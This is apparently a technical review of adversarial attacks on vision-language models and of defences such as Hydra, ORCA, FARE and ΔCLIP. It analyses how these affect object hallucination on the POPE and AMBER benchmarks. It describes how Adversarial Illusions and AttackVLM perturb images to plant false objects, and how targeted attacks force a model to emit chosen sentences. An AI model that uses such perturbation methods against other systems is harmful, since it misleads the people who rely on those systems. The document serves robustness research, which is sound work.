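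where E and T are the image and text encoders and y is the target text. It works extremely well on the encoder it was built for. Against ImageBind, changes of at most 1/255 were enough to make 93% of images match the attacker's chosen label. At 16/255, every image did, and the average similarity to the false label was 0.96, compared with 0.29 for images and their true labels.

AttackVLM, from Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, starts from a false caption. An image generator draws a picture of the caption, and the attack alters the original image until an encoder produces similar features for both images. The attack then tests small random changes to the altered image and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that brings a model's text output closer to the false caption.

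For the Hydra and ORCA tests, the team built Adversarial Illusions on ImageBind with a budget of 16/255, and AttackVLM on the UniDiffuser model with a budget of 8/255. Both are non-adaptive transfer attacks. The false targets were objects missing from the photographs.

The tests were small, so differences of two or three points on one split could easily be due to chance. Each POPE split had 300 questions, six for each of 50 images, and the AMBER test used 50 images. At 85% accuracy, 300 independent questions give a standard error of about two points, and six questions about one image aren't fully independent.

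### Hydra compared with earlier methods

Yu and colleagues rebuilt Woodpecker and LogicCheckGPT with Llama 3.2 in place of GPT-3.5, so that every system used the same language model. These are the accuracies for mPLUG-Owl, a VLM from 2023, on the random split:

| Method | Clean | Adversarial Illusions | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 51.3% | 51.0% |
| Woodpecker | 87.3% | 77.7% | 84.0% |
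| LogicCheckGPT | 89.7% | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Hydra | 94.7% | 86.0% | 88.7% |

Hydra was clearly the most accurate on clean images, but under both attacks it only tied with LogicCheckGPT. Under Adversarial Illusions, Hydra lost 8.7 points, Woodpecker 9.6 and LogicCheckGPT 3.7. LogicCheckGPT lost the least even though it uses no outside models, which is some evidence against the idea that outside models provide the protection.

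The attack may have had little effect on mPLUG-Owl. The unaided model's scores don't show whether it did, because the model answered "yes" to 96% of the clean questions and about 99% of the attacked ones. Its accuracy was already near chance, so an attack could hardly lower it. LogicCheckGPT uses mPLUG-Owl's descriptions instead of its yes/no answers, and its small drop suggests that those descriptions stayed fairly accurate under attack. If so, the larger drops for Woodpecker and Hydra came mainly from their outside tools, which the attack can also mislead.

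The ordering is similar with LLaVA-1.5 on the popular split. Under Adversarial Illusions, Hydra fell from 93.7% to 87.3%, LogicCheckGPT from 85.3% to 84.3%, and Woodpecker from 85.0% to 73.3%. This time Hydra stayed ahead, though it again lost more than LogicCheckGPT.

The results for Qwen-VL-Chat, the strongest of the three VLMs that both papers tested, are much less favourable. These are from the co-occurrence split:

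| Method | Clean | AttackVLM | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 82.3% | 3.4 points |
| Woodpecker | 76.7% | 67.3% | 9.4 points |
| LogicCheckGPT | 82.0% | 72.3% | 9.7 points |
| Hydra | 92.3% | 83.7% | 8.6 points |

Woodpecker and LogicCheckGPT made Qwen-VL-Chat less accurate even before the attack, so their low scores under attack partly reflect that earlier loss. Hydra raised the model's score by 6.6 points on clean images but by only 1.4 under attack. With any of the three methods, the attack lowered the score more than twice as much as it did for Qwen-VL-Chat alone.

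The rebuilt versions may not represent the originals fairly. In Wu and colleagues' own tests, LogicCheckGPT raised Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy on the co-occurrence split from 86.7% to 89.0%. Replacing GPT-3.5 with an open model, Vicuna, still gave 87.7%, so the change of language model doesn't obviously explain the poor result. The rebuilt version seems to have removed far too many real objects. On the random split, it answered "yes" to only 30% of the questions, although half of the objects were present. Its accuracy of 80.3% implies that it never answered "yes" for an absent object but missed about 59 of 150 real ones. Wrong thresholds for removing objects would produce that pattern, but the paper doesn't report which thresholds the rebuilt version used.

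### ORCA's average gain of 20 points

Yu and colleagues designed ORCA to reduce hallucination and describe its resistance to attack as "emergent", meaning that it appeared without any adversarial training or other defence. Their main evidence is an average gain of 20.11 points on POPE, which the abstract presents as a result on attacked images. The figures for each VLM, averaged over the three splits, are:

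| VLM | Clean, alone → with ORCA | Adversarial Illusions | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 52.1% → 92.3% | 50.4% → 85.0% | 50.3% → 87.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 72.3% → 93.0% | 62.3% → 84.6% | 66.2% → 86.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 87.3% → 93.0% | 79.4% → 79.8% | 83.0% → 83.7% |

The average gain is 20.11 points only if the clean images are included. For the two attacks alone, it is about 19.1 points. The choice of VLMs affects the average far more. mPLUG-Owl's bias toward answering yes keeps its score near 50% in every column, so any system that answers most of the questions correctly will show a gain of 35 points or more over it. That gain reflects how unsuitable mPLUG-Owl is for yes/no questions. Without mPLUG-Owl, the average gain under attack is about 10.8 points.

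Even that figure is an average of two very different results. ORCA raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy by 20.7 points on clean images and 22.3 under Adversarial Illusions. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the gain shrank from 5.7 points to 0.3 under Adversarial Illusions, and on the co-occurrence split the model was slightly less accurate with ORCA (77.0%) than without it (79.7%). The attack lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy by 7.9 points without ORCA and by 13.2 with it.

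ORCA's accuracy fell by more than the unaided model's in five of the six combinations of VLM and attack. This means little for mPLUG-Owl, because the unaided model's accuracy was already too low to fall much. But it does mean that ORCA made Qwen-VL-Chat's answers more sensitive to the attacks, even though they were no less accurate on average.

### Missed objects and invented objects

The kinds of errors behind these scores help explain why the two VLMs differ. Each split has 150 questions about objects that are present and 150 about objects that are absent, so the published accuracy and F1 scores are enough to work out how many objects a system missed and how many it invented. For the co-occurrence split, the counts are:

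| System | Clean: missed | Clean: invented | Adversarial Illusions: missed | Adversarial Illusions: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 20 | 70 | 8 | 107 |
| MiniGPT-4 with ORCA | 15 | 9 | 37 | 21 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 21 | 22 | 50 | 11 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat with ORCA | 19 | 4 | 61 | 8 |

The attack made MiniGPT-4 invent more objects, and ORCA removed most of them. The same attack made Qwen-VL-Chat invent half as many objects as before but miss more than twice as many. ORCA is built to catch false claims that an object is present, and Qwen-VL-Chat's answers had few of those left to correct. Qwen-VL-Chat missed even more real objects with ORCA than without it. AttackVLM also made Qwen-VL-Chat miss objects, 49 without ORCA and 46 with it.

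This seems odd because the attacks were meant to make absent objects appear, but pushing an image's features towards a false object also pushes them away from what the picture shows. If the push is too weak or too poorly matched to the VLM to create the false object, it may still make the real objects harder to recognise. The false object also might not be the one the POPE question asks about.

Under attack, MiniGPT-4 answered "yes" to 249 of the 300 questions (83%), so part of ORCA's benefit there comes from correcting a yes-bias, as with mPLUG-Owl. However, the rise from 70 to 107 invented objects indicates that the attack also had a real effect.

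So this kind of hallucination fix can protect against an attack that causes hallucinations but may do nothing against one that hides objects. Accuracy on POPE combines both kinds of error, reporting objects that aren't there and missing ones that are.

### Does the benefit come from model diversity?

ORCA might help because its questions expose hallucinations, including those caused by an attack. Or its extra models might correctly identify objects that the VLM gets wrong, in which case both the protection and the drop in hallucinations would come from using different encoders.

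The results on clean images suggest that the gains come from the extra models. The three VLMs scored between 92.3% and 93.0% with ORCA, and between 52.1% and 87.3% without it. As with Woodpecker, the choice of VLM made almost no difference. DETR is also unusually well suited to POPE, because developers normally train it on MSCOCO, the source of POPE's photographs.

Whether an illusion transfers between encoders also depends heavily on how similar the encoders are. The illusions that Zhang, Jha and colleagues built on ImageBind fooled a closely related encoder, OpenCLIP-ViT, 100% of the time, but never fooled two encoders based on ResNet-50, which has a different design. A system that uses both kinds of encoder could therefore receive one false answer and one correct one, and the disagreement would prompt it to check further.

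That protection weakens when the attacker targets more than one model. The same team built images using two encoders at once, one of each design, and fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP, which is based on ResNet-50, 90% of the time. ORCA's tests used only one source model per attack. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) studied a related setting in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, where one VLM contains several vision encoders and the attacker has full access. They found that the weakest encoder limited the robustness of the whole model.

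Agreement between models is also weaker evidence of a correct answer under attack than on clean images, where their mistakes are more likely to be independent. *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), a study of systems made of several AI agents, reports that attacks on perception more often caused errors shared by several agents than errors confined to one (58.8% against 40.9%). Yu and colleagues themselves list confident but wrong agreement between models as a limitation of ORCA.

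Some defences use cross-checking without trying to reduce hallucination. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that passes an attacked image through a generative model to produce several cleaned-up versions, then combines the results. This cut the success rate of Adversarial Illusions on ImageBind to nearly zero. *MirrorCheck* (2024) describes a detector that generates a new image from the VLM's caption and compares it with the original using randomly chosen encoders. If the two don't match, the original was probably attacked. Both methods suggest that comparing several versions of an image can help against attacks, whether or not it also catches ordinary hallucinations.

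LogicCheckGPT is the best evidence that questioning a VLM can help without extra vision models, since it matched Hydra on mPLUG-Owl under both attacks. But it lost 9.7 points on Qwen-VL-Chat, so the benefit depends on the VLM.

One control would be to run ORCA's tools without any VLM. If the tools alone scored about 93% on clean images and 85% under attack, the VLM and most of the questioning would be unnecessary for these tests. Another control would be to keep the questions but send them all to one model. Neither paper includes either control, so the claim that structured reasoning produces the robustness is still unproven.

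### Fewer objects and slower answers

Hydra's captions leave out more of what is in the picture. The table shows AMBER results without and with Hydra:

| VLM and images | Objects covered | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, clean | 66.2% → 52.7% | 84% → 26% |
| MiniGPT-4, Adversarial Illusions | 64.0% → 45.8% | 74% → 38% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, clean | 57.8% → 46.9% | 40% → 8% |
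| Qwen-VL-Chat, Adversarial Illusions | 51.6% → 41.8% | 34% → 24% |

Hydra reduced coverage by 5 to 18 points on all three VLMs, both on clean images and under each of the two attacks. Yu and colleagues call this a natural trade-off, because Hydra mentions an object only when it has enough evidence. The ORCA paper does not report coverage, explaining that the system is meant to suppress hallucinations rather than find as many objects as possible.

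The omission makes the caption results look better than they are. Under Adversarial Illusions, the share of MiniGPT-4's descriptions with a hallucination fell by 36 points, or nearly half. But CHAIR fell only from 17.7% to 14.5%, so Hydra's captions were only a little more reliable per object, and much of the larger improvement probably came from mentioning fewer objects. On clean images, CHAIR fell from 16.3% to 8.7%, so Hydra did more there than mention fewer objects.

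*HYDRA* and *ORCA* report different CHAIR scores for Qwen-VL-Chat under the same attack, although the other scores they share for that test are identical. *HYDRA* reports a fall from 10.4% to 3.0%, while *ORCA* reports a fall from 10.4% to 9.3%. The 9.3% figure fits better with the fact that 24% of the descriptions contained hallucinations.

ORCA is also about 33 times slower than a VLM alone on POPE. Yu and colleagues consider this acceptable in medicine and remote sensing, where errors have serious consequences, and note that they haven't optimised the system. But missing an object can be serious in those fields too, and missed objects were the errors ORCA handled worst under attack.

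*Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent, narrower check, which asks about an object in several equivalent ways and tests whether the answers stay the same and keep pointing to the same region of the image. It combines the scores from these two tests with a geometric mean, so 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3 rather than the 0.5 of an ordinary average. On LLaVA-1.5, this lowered CHAIRs from 49.4% to 32.8% and raised accuracy on the co-occurrence split by 3.2 points. The check should catch hallucinations that change with the wording or have no clear location, but a targeted attack could make a false object appear in the same place every time.

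## Does a more robust vision encoder make the model hallucinate less?

Researchers have also tested the reverse, by making the vision encoder robust to attack, putting it into a VLM, and measuring hallucination on ordinary images. Robust encoders generally lowered the model's POPE score, by roughly 3 to 12 points, but POPE counts missed objects as errors as well as invented ones. With FARE, a widely tested robust encoder, the model missed more real objects and invented slightly fewer.

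### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, θ, to lower its loss on clean images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging version of each image that the perturbation budget allows:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

The attacker seeks the inner maximum, which developers approximate with PGD while they seek the outer minimum. For each batch of images, they run a few PGD steps against the current weights, then update the weights on the attacked images. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

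That would take a great deal of computation for a whole VLM. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, trained only the vision encoder. They started from the original CLIP and made two passes over ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP. They then put the new encoder into LLaVA-1.5 without changing the projector or the language model. This only works if the new encoder's output still resembles the output that the language model was trained to use.

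### What TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP preserve

TeCoA, a method from 2023, trains the encoder with class labels. It turns each ImageNet class k into a text t_k, "A photo of a [class]", and trains the encoder to match the attacked image with the right text:

loss = −log[ exp(s_y) ÷ Σₖ exp(s_k) ], where s_k = cos( E(x + δ), T(t_k) )

Here E is the vision encoder, T is CLIP's text encoder and y is the correct class. Schlarmann and colleagues point out two problems. The loss depends only on the ImageNet classes, so if the label is "dog", the encoder can discard information about the bench beside the dog without increasing the loss. The loss also doesn't depend on the image vector's length, because cosine similarity uses only direction. The encoder could double the length of one vector and halve another without changing the loss, but LLaVA's projector uses the full vector, so its input would be very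 different.

FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), which they propose instead, uses no labels or text. It keeps the attacked image's vector close to the one that the original CLIP encoder, E₀, produces for the clean image:

loss = max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ‖ E(x + δ) − E₀(x) ‖²

The permitted perturbations include δ = 0, which leaves the image unchanged, so a low loss also keeps the clean image's vector near its original position. FARE should therefore preserve information about the bench as well as the dog, to the extent that CLIP encoded both.

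This argument has a gap, because the FARE loss does not directly constrain the vectors that LLaVA uses. To save memory, the loss covers only the class token, a single vector that summarises the image, whereas LLaVA uses the vectors of individual patches from an earlier layer. The team tried including all the tokens and found no improvement, so the omission may not matter much.

In *Sim-CLIP*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) replaced FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity, so the loss again ignores vector length. They also took both the clean and attacked vectors from the encoder they were training, so the frozen original no longer serves as an anchor. One reason they give for dropping squared distance is that it favours similarity between pixels, but FARE compares embeddings, not pixels. They report that LLaVA's captions were as good with Sim-CLIP as with the original encoder, but another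 team later found them clearly worse.

### What the robust encoders gained and lost

Schlarmann and colleagues trained encoders with each method at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's F1 score on clean POPE images, averaged over the three splits, and its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs.

| Encoder (training budget) | POPE F1 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked at 2/255 | VQAv2, attacked at 4/255 |
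|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 84.5% | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 75.9% | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE (2/255) | 80.8% | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 72.2% | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE (4/255) | 76.3% | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

These were white-box attacks on the complete model, including the robust encoder, so the gains are much better established than those of most hallucination fixes. Accuracy under attack rose from almost nothing to between 22% and 41%. The drop in accuracy under attack shrank from 74.5 points for the original CLIP to 37.8 for FARE and 31.5 for TeCoA at the larger training budget. TeCoA's smaller drop reflects its lower clean accuracy. The two had about the same accuracy under attack at 4/255, given a standard error of about two points with 500 samples.

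The team also tried to force LLaVA to produce six chosen sentences, such as "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." The attack succeeded on every image with the original CLIP and on none with the encoders trained at 4/255. But blocking the attacker's sentence didn't guarantee a correct caption. In one example, LLaVA with TeCoA described an attacked picture of a yellow train as a yellow bus at a gas station.

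POPE scores fell with every robust encoder, and they fell further with the larger training budget. Schlarmann and colleagues write that FARE leads to a lower hallucination rate, but they are comparing it with TeCoA. FARE scored 3.7 points lower than the original CLIP at the smaller budget and 8.2 points lower at the larger one.

The training objective affects how much robustness a model gains for a given drop in POPE score. FARE trained at 4/255 and TeCoA trained at 2/255 had nearly the same POPE score (76.3% and 75.9%), but FARE was 8.7 points more accurate on VQAv2 under the stronger attack. Accuracy on science questions, some of which a model can answer from general knowledge, fell much less than the POPE score, from 64.5% with the original CLIP to 62.3% with the more robust version of FARE.

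Measurements of the encoders partly explain the difference between the objectives. On clean images, the average squared distance from the original CLIP vector was 48 for FARE and 293 for TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. Under attack, FARE's average rose to 82, still well below TeCoA's on clean images. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because TeCoA trained at 2/255 had an average squared distance of 237 on clean images, about five times that of FARE trained at 4/255, and scored almost the same on POPE.

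*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison, training both methods on MSCOCO. FARE again did better than TeCoA on VQAv2, scoring 67.6% versus 61.4% on clean images and 33.0% versus 30.7% under attack at 4/255. Adding whole captions to the FARE objective raised average accuracy under attack at 2/255 from 29.0% to 30.1% across four sets of questions, but adding class labels lowered it to 25.9%. This supports the argument that labels push the encoder to discard useful information.

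### Robust encoders trained on web-scale data

Two passes over ImageNet is far less training than CLIP received. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) used two larger encoders, ViT-H and ViT-G, whose developers had trained them on attacked images from the start, first with web-scale collections of images and text and finally with ImageNet. The team then trained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with each encoder, using LLaVA's standard procedure.

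As with ORCA, the published accuracy and F1 scores give how many objects each model missed and how many it invented. The counts below are for the co-occurrence split, which here has 1,500 questions about present objects and 1,500 about absent ones. The F1 score is again an average over all three splits.

| Encoder | POPE F1 | Missed | Invented | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
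| Original CLIP | 86.3% | 302 | 130 | 75.7% | 0.5% |
| FARE | 77.7% | 510 | 112 | 66.6% | 28.9% |
| ViT-H | 82.0% | 325 | 304 | 66.4% | 48.5% |
| ViT-G | 82.9% | 325 | 257 | 68.0% | 49.3% |

Sim-CLIP had the lowest F1 score, 74.3%, as one might expect from an objective that doesn't tie the encoder to the original CLIP.

The large encoders were about as accurate as FARE on clean questions and much more accurate under attack, where their accuracy dropped about half as much. They also had higher F1 scores on POPE than FARE, though lower than the original CLIP's. Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale robust encoders control object hallucination substantially better than FARE.

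The counts support the opposite conclusion if hallucination means inventing objects. With FARE, the model missed 208 more objects than with the original CLIP and invented 18 fewer. With ViT-G, it missed almost the same number as with the original CLIP but invented nearly twice as many. With ViT-H, it made slightly more errors in total than with FARE on this split (629 against 622), but its F1 score was higher (78.9% against 76.1%) because F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers.

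FARE's low count of invented objects isn't good evidence of better vision either. The model answered "yes" to 37% of the questions with FARE and 44% with the original CLIP, so it may just have been more cautious.

This result tests the idea that unstable visual features cause hallucination. FARE's output moved about eleven times less under attack than CLIP's, measured by squared distance from the original clean vector (82 against 904). If instability were a major cause of invented objects, such a large improvement should have removed many of them. The number fell by only 14%, and greater caution could explain that drop. The test isn't clean, because FARE also seems to lose visual detail, which could cause new hallucinations that offset the gains from stability.

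The reason ViT-G and ViT-H led to more invented objects is less clear. A language model trained with an encoder that leaves out some detail may learn to fill the gaps with objects that usually appear alongside those in the image. ViT-G added 127 invented objects on the co-occurrence split and only 57 on the popular split, which fits this explanation, but the co-occurrence split is harder for most models anyway.

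### Pairing a robust encoder with CLIP

A developer might hope to get CLIP's accuracy and ViT-G's robustness by using both encoders. Malik and colleagues gave each encoder its own projector and trained the language model on the combined output. The table shows the results. Captions of MSCOCO images are scored by CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people and can exceed 100. The attack was a single run of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and was weaker than the attack in the previous table.

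| Encoders | POPE F1 | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.3% | 126.5 | 12.4 |
| FARE | 77.7% | 117.9 | 61.1 |
| ViT-G | 82.9% | 110.4 | 93.2 |
| ViT-G and CLIP | 86.3% | 125.9 | 18.1 |
| ViT-G and FARE | 78.7% | 116.8 | 64.8 |
| ViT-G and ViT-H | 81.3% | 108.9 | 94.4 |

Adding CLIP to ViT-G raised the POPE score by 3.4 points, but only to the level of CLIP alone. ViT-H with CLIP scored 86.7%, hardly better. Adding FARE lowered ViT-G's score by more than four points. The team think this happened because FARE's fine-tuning damaged CLIP's ability to generalise.

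Adding CLIP also removed most of the robustness, lowering the caption score under attack from 93.2 to 18.1. This is the weakest-encoder problem mentioned earlier. The attacker only has to mislead CLIP, because the correct information from ViT-G doesn't outweigh CLIP's incorrect information.

The errors on clean images suggest a more specific explanation, that the language model relied mostly on the encoder from the CLIP family. With ViT-G and CLIP, the model missed 307 objects and invented 122 on the co-occurrence split, almost the same as with CLIP alone. With ViT-G and FARE, it missed 480 and invented 133, much closer to FARE's pattern than to ViT-G's. If the language model makes little use of ViT-G's output, ViT-G can't protect it. But the CLIP-family encoder was also the less robust one in every pair, so these results can't separate the two explanations. Attacking one encoder at a time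 would help to tell them apart.

FARE probably makes the model miss objects because its vectors contain less information about them. When a developer puts FARE into a finished VLM, the language model also receives slightly unfamiliar vectors, a problem that retraining might solve. But the projectors and language model in the ViT-G and FARE pair had trained with both encoders, and the model still missed 480 objects.

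### Is the cost inherent?

Low image resolution explains little of the gap. Schlarmann and colleagues trained their encoders on images 224 pixels square, while LLaVA-1.5 normally uses 336. With patches 14 pixels wide, the smaller images have 256 patches instead of 576, which makes small objects easier to miss. But when Malik and colleagues retrained FARE at 336 pixels for their 2026 study of multimodal robustness, it scored 77.1% on POPE, against 86.4% for the original CLIP.

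The limited training matters more. In the same study, an encoder of CLIP's size reached 83.4% after adversarial training on web-scale images and text, without a final ImageNet stage. LLaVA's other parts were also retrained, so the encoder may not account for all of the improvement. Still, at least two thirds of FARE's loss on POPE seems avoidable.

Training on ImageNet may account for some of the lost performance. The Robust-LLaVA team also trained LLaVA with an ordinary ImageNet classifier that had received no adversarial training. On clean images, this model scored 106.5 on captioning and had 11.2% accuracy on questions about text in images, below ViT-G (110.4 and 24.3%) and far below CLIP (126.5 and 44.1%). An encoder can evidently lose a lot of useful detail by learning to classify ImageNet photographs, even without adversarial training. This encoder was smaller than ViT-G and saw less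 varied data, so the two are only loosely comparable.

Some of what an encoder loses by becoming more robust does seem unavoidable. Suppose a photograph shows a pale bird against a pale sky, and each of the bird's pixel values differs from the sky's by at most 8 out of 255. A second photograph is identical but has no bird. With a budget of 4/255, an attacker can turn either photograph into the same image, halfway between them. FARE requires the encoder to give that image the original encoder's vectors for both photographs. If those vectors are a distance d apart, the best compromise is their midpoint, which leaves a squared error of d²/4 for each photograph. More training data cannot remove that error. An encoder that withstands every change within the budget has to ignore differences this faint.

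Results on ordinary image damage fit this argument. Malik and colleagues measured how much the MSCOCO caption score fell between the mildest and the most severe level of each type:

| Damage | CLIP | FARE | ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 14% | 50% | 25% |
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 28% |
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 57% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 96% |

Large-scale training recovered much of what FARE lost on snow and noise, and ViT-G handled noise better than CLIP did. Large-scale training did not help with low contrast, which shrinks the differences between pixel values until many of them fall within the attack budget. The same was true on VQAv2, where low contrast reduced accuracy by 13% with CLIP, 31% with FARE and 39% with ViT-G. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) similarly reports that robust versions of CLIP did worse than the original in most tests of natural variation.

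Most objects in ordinary photographs stand out by far more than 8 levels, so this inherent disadvantage should be small on a benchmark such as POPE. ViT-G missed only 23 more of the 1,500 objects than CLIP did. The disadvantage could be much larger for night-time driving or medical scans, where the important details are often faint.

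## Does training the whole model on attacked images improve both?

In the experiments described so far, developers trained only the vision encoder on attacked images. If they retrained the rest of the VLM, they used clean ones. Two teams have also trained the projector and language model on attacked images, and a third has trained the encoder through a complete VLM. All three teams' models withstand attacks far better than ordinary LLaVA. On POPE, the models beat FARE, but each scored about 1 to 3 points below ordinary LLaVA.

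### Attacks in pre-training and again in tuning

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a version of CLIP on attacked images from the start, instead of repairing a finished one. They call it ΔCLIP. Their method has two stages:

1. Take a batch of web images with their captions. Alter each image so that the encoder matches it to the wrong caption, then update the encoder to match the altered image to the right one.
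2. Build a LLaVA model on this encoder and train it to answer questions about images. Alter each image so that the model predicts the wrong next word, then update the model to predict the right one anyway.

For image i in a batch, the main part of the first-stage loss is

loss = −log[ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ], where sᵢⱼ = cos( E(xᵢ + δᵢ), T(tⱼ) )

Here tⱼ is the caption of image j, T is a text encoder that the team had already trained on clean data, and τ is a learned constant. The loss resembles TeCoA's but uses whole captions instead of class labels. An encoder that discards the bench beside the dog has a higher loss whenever a caption mentions the bench, which may be why ΔCLIP keeps more detail than TeCoA.

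ΔCLIP's training used about 5.8 billion image samples, more than 2,000 times as many as FARE used in its two passes over ImageNet. It took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

The table shows LLaVA-1.5's results with each encoder. "Tuning" refers to the second stage, and the last two columns give accuracy under white-box attack.

| Encoder and tuning | POPE F1 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
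|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary tuning | 85.9% | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 75.0% | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE | 77.8% | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP, ordinary tuning | 84.8% | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, tuning attacked at 4/255 | 84.2% | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| ΔCLIP, tuning attacked at 8/255 | 83.0% | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Most of the robustness comes from the first stage. Also using attacked images in tuning helps most against strong attacks. An attack at 8/255 lowered accuracy by 33.7 points after ordinary tuning and by 17.1 points after tuning on images attacked at the same strength. Compared with ordinary tuning, tuning on these attacked images lowered accuracy on clean questions by 5.3 points and the POPE score by 1.8 points.

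Wang and colleagues also repeated the test of whether an attack can force a model to produce chosen sentences. At 4/255, the attack again failed against every robust model, but the captions those models produced instead differed greatly in quality. The average CIDEr score was 65 with TeCoA, 80 with FARE, and 113 with ΔCLIP after tuning at 4/255. The team suspect that TeCoA is robust partly because the text it generates depends little on the image.

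Reducing hallucinations and resisting adversarial images can conflict. A model that ignores the image can't be misled by changes to it, but everything it says about the image is a guess. Adversarial training can therefore lower the model's loss on attacked images by making it depend less on the image, which would make it hallucinate more on ordinary images.

At a budget of 16/255, which is large enough to be visible, the attack made the model produce the target sentence in 65% of attempts with FARE and in 3% with ΔCLIP after tuning at 8/255. Each figure comes from only 60 attempts. Some of the images altered to attack the adversarially tuned models seemed to contain fragments of the target sentence as visible text, so the attacker apparently had to start writing the message into the picture.

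### Keeping the encoder frozen

Malik and colleagues tested a similar idea with the CLIP-sized encoder mentioned earlier, which had been adversarially trained on web-scale data. They first trained the projector on clean images, as in LLaVA's standard procedure. In the second stage, they attacked each training image with three steps of PGD at 4/255, using the gradients of the whole VLM. They then updated the projector and language model to give the right answer despite the attack, while the encoder stayed frozen.

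They then attacked the finished models at 8/255. The attack works through several correct answers for each question, then tries again at higher numerical precision on any image where the first rounds failed. Accuracy here is averaged over four sets of questions about images.

| Encoder and tuning | POPE F1 | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary tuning | 86.35% | 54.6% | 0.0% | 54.6 |
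| FARE, ordinary tuning | 77.06% | 48.5% | 14.2% | 34.4 |
| Sim-CLIP, ordinary tuning | 74.33% | 46.4% | 13.1% | 33.3 |
| Robust encoder, ordinary tuning | 83.42% | 51.9% | 25.9% | 25.9 |
| Robust encoder, attacks in second stage | 84.80% | 49.4% | 30.2% | 19.3 |
| Robust encoder, attacks in both stages | 83.78% | 48.8% | 30.7% | 18.0 |

With the same frozen encoder, training on attacked images in the second stage raised accuracy under attack by 4.3 points and the POPE score by 1.4, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.4. Testing only with a weaker attack, run against a single correct answer, would have missed most of the robustness gain, because accuracy under that attack rose only from 32.5% to 34.0%.

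When the team also trained the encoder during this stage, the average caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. They conclude that once an encoder is robust, its robustness needs protecting. Wang and colleagues updated their encoder at a twentieth of the learning rate they used for the rest of the model, and still gained robustness. The size of the updates may explain the difference.

Neither team could get the same training to work with ordinary CLIP. Wang and colleagues say their attempt produced a completely crashed model. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy on clean questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the strong attack stayed at zero.

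The model evidently still depended on the encoder's output, and an attacker could still change that output to anything they wanted. If the failure had come from the language model learning to ignore the images, the attack would have made no difference, and accuracy would have stayed near 36.5%. So the language model doesn't seem able to learn to compensate for an encoder this fragile, which fits the earlier argument that correcting the language side leaves the encoder's weakness in place.

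### Four baselines, two conclusions

Both teams present their POPE results as good news about hallucination. The abstract of *Double Visual Defense* promises "fewer hallucinations" than the baselines. Malik and colleagues conclude that robust training "improves semantic grounding rather than degrading it", although they also note that the original CLIP scored highest. Here is how their best variant, at 84.80%, compares with the four obvious alternatives:

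| Compared with | Difference in POPE F1 | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Sim-CLIP | +10.47 | Encoder's adversarial training, and attacks in tuning |
| FARE | +7.74 | Encoder's adversarial training, and attacks in tuning |
| Same robust encoder, ordinary tuning | +1.38 | Only the attacks in tuning |
| CLIP, ordinary tuning | −1.55 | Any use of attacked images, and the encoder's training data |

The comparisons with FARE and Sim-CLIP show that adversarial training on billions of captioned images does less damage than brief adversarial training on ImageNet. They can't show that adversarial training reduces hallucination, because FARE and Sim-CLIP went through it too.

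Every robust variant is slightly worse than ordinary LLaVA, which is the relevant baseline for a product that nobody will attack. The new models are much better than FARE, and that comparison is more useful when attacks are likely and the choice is among robust models.

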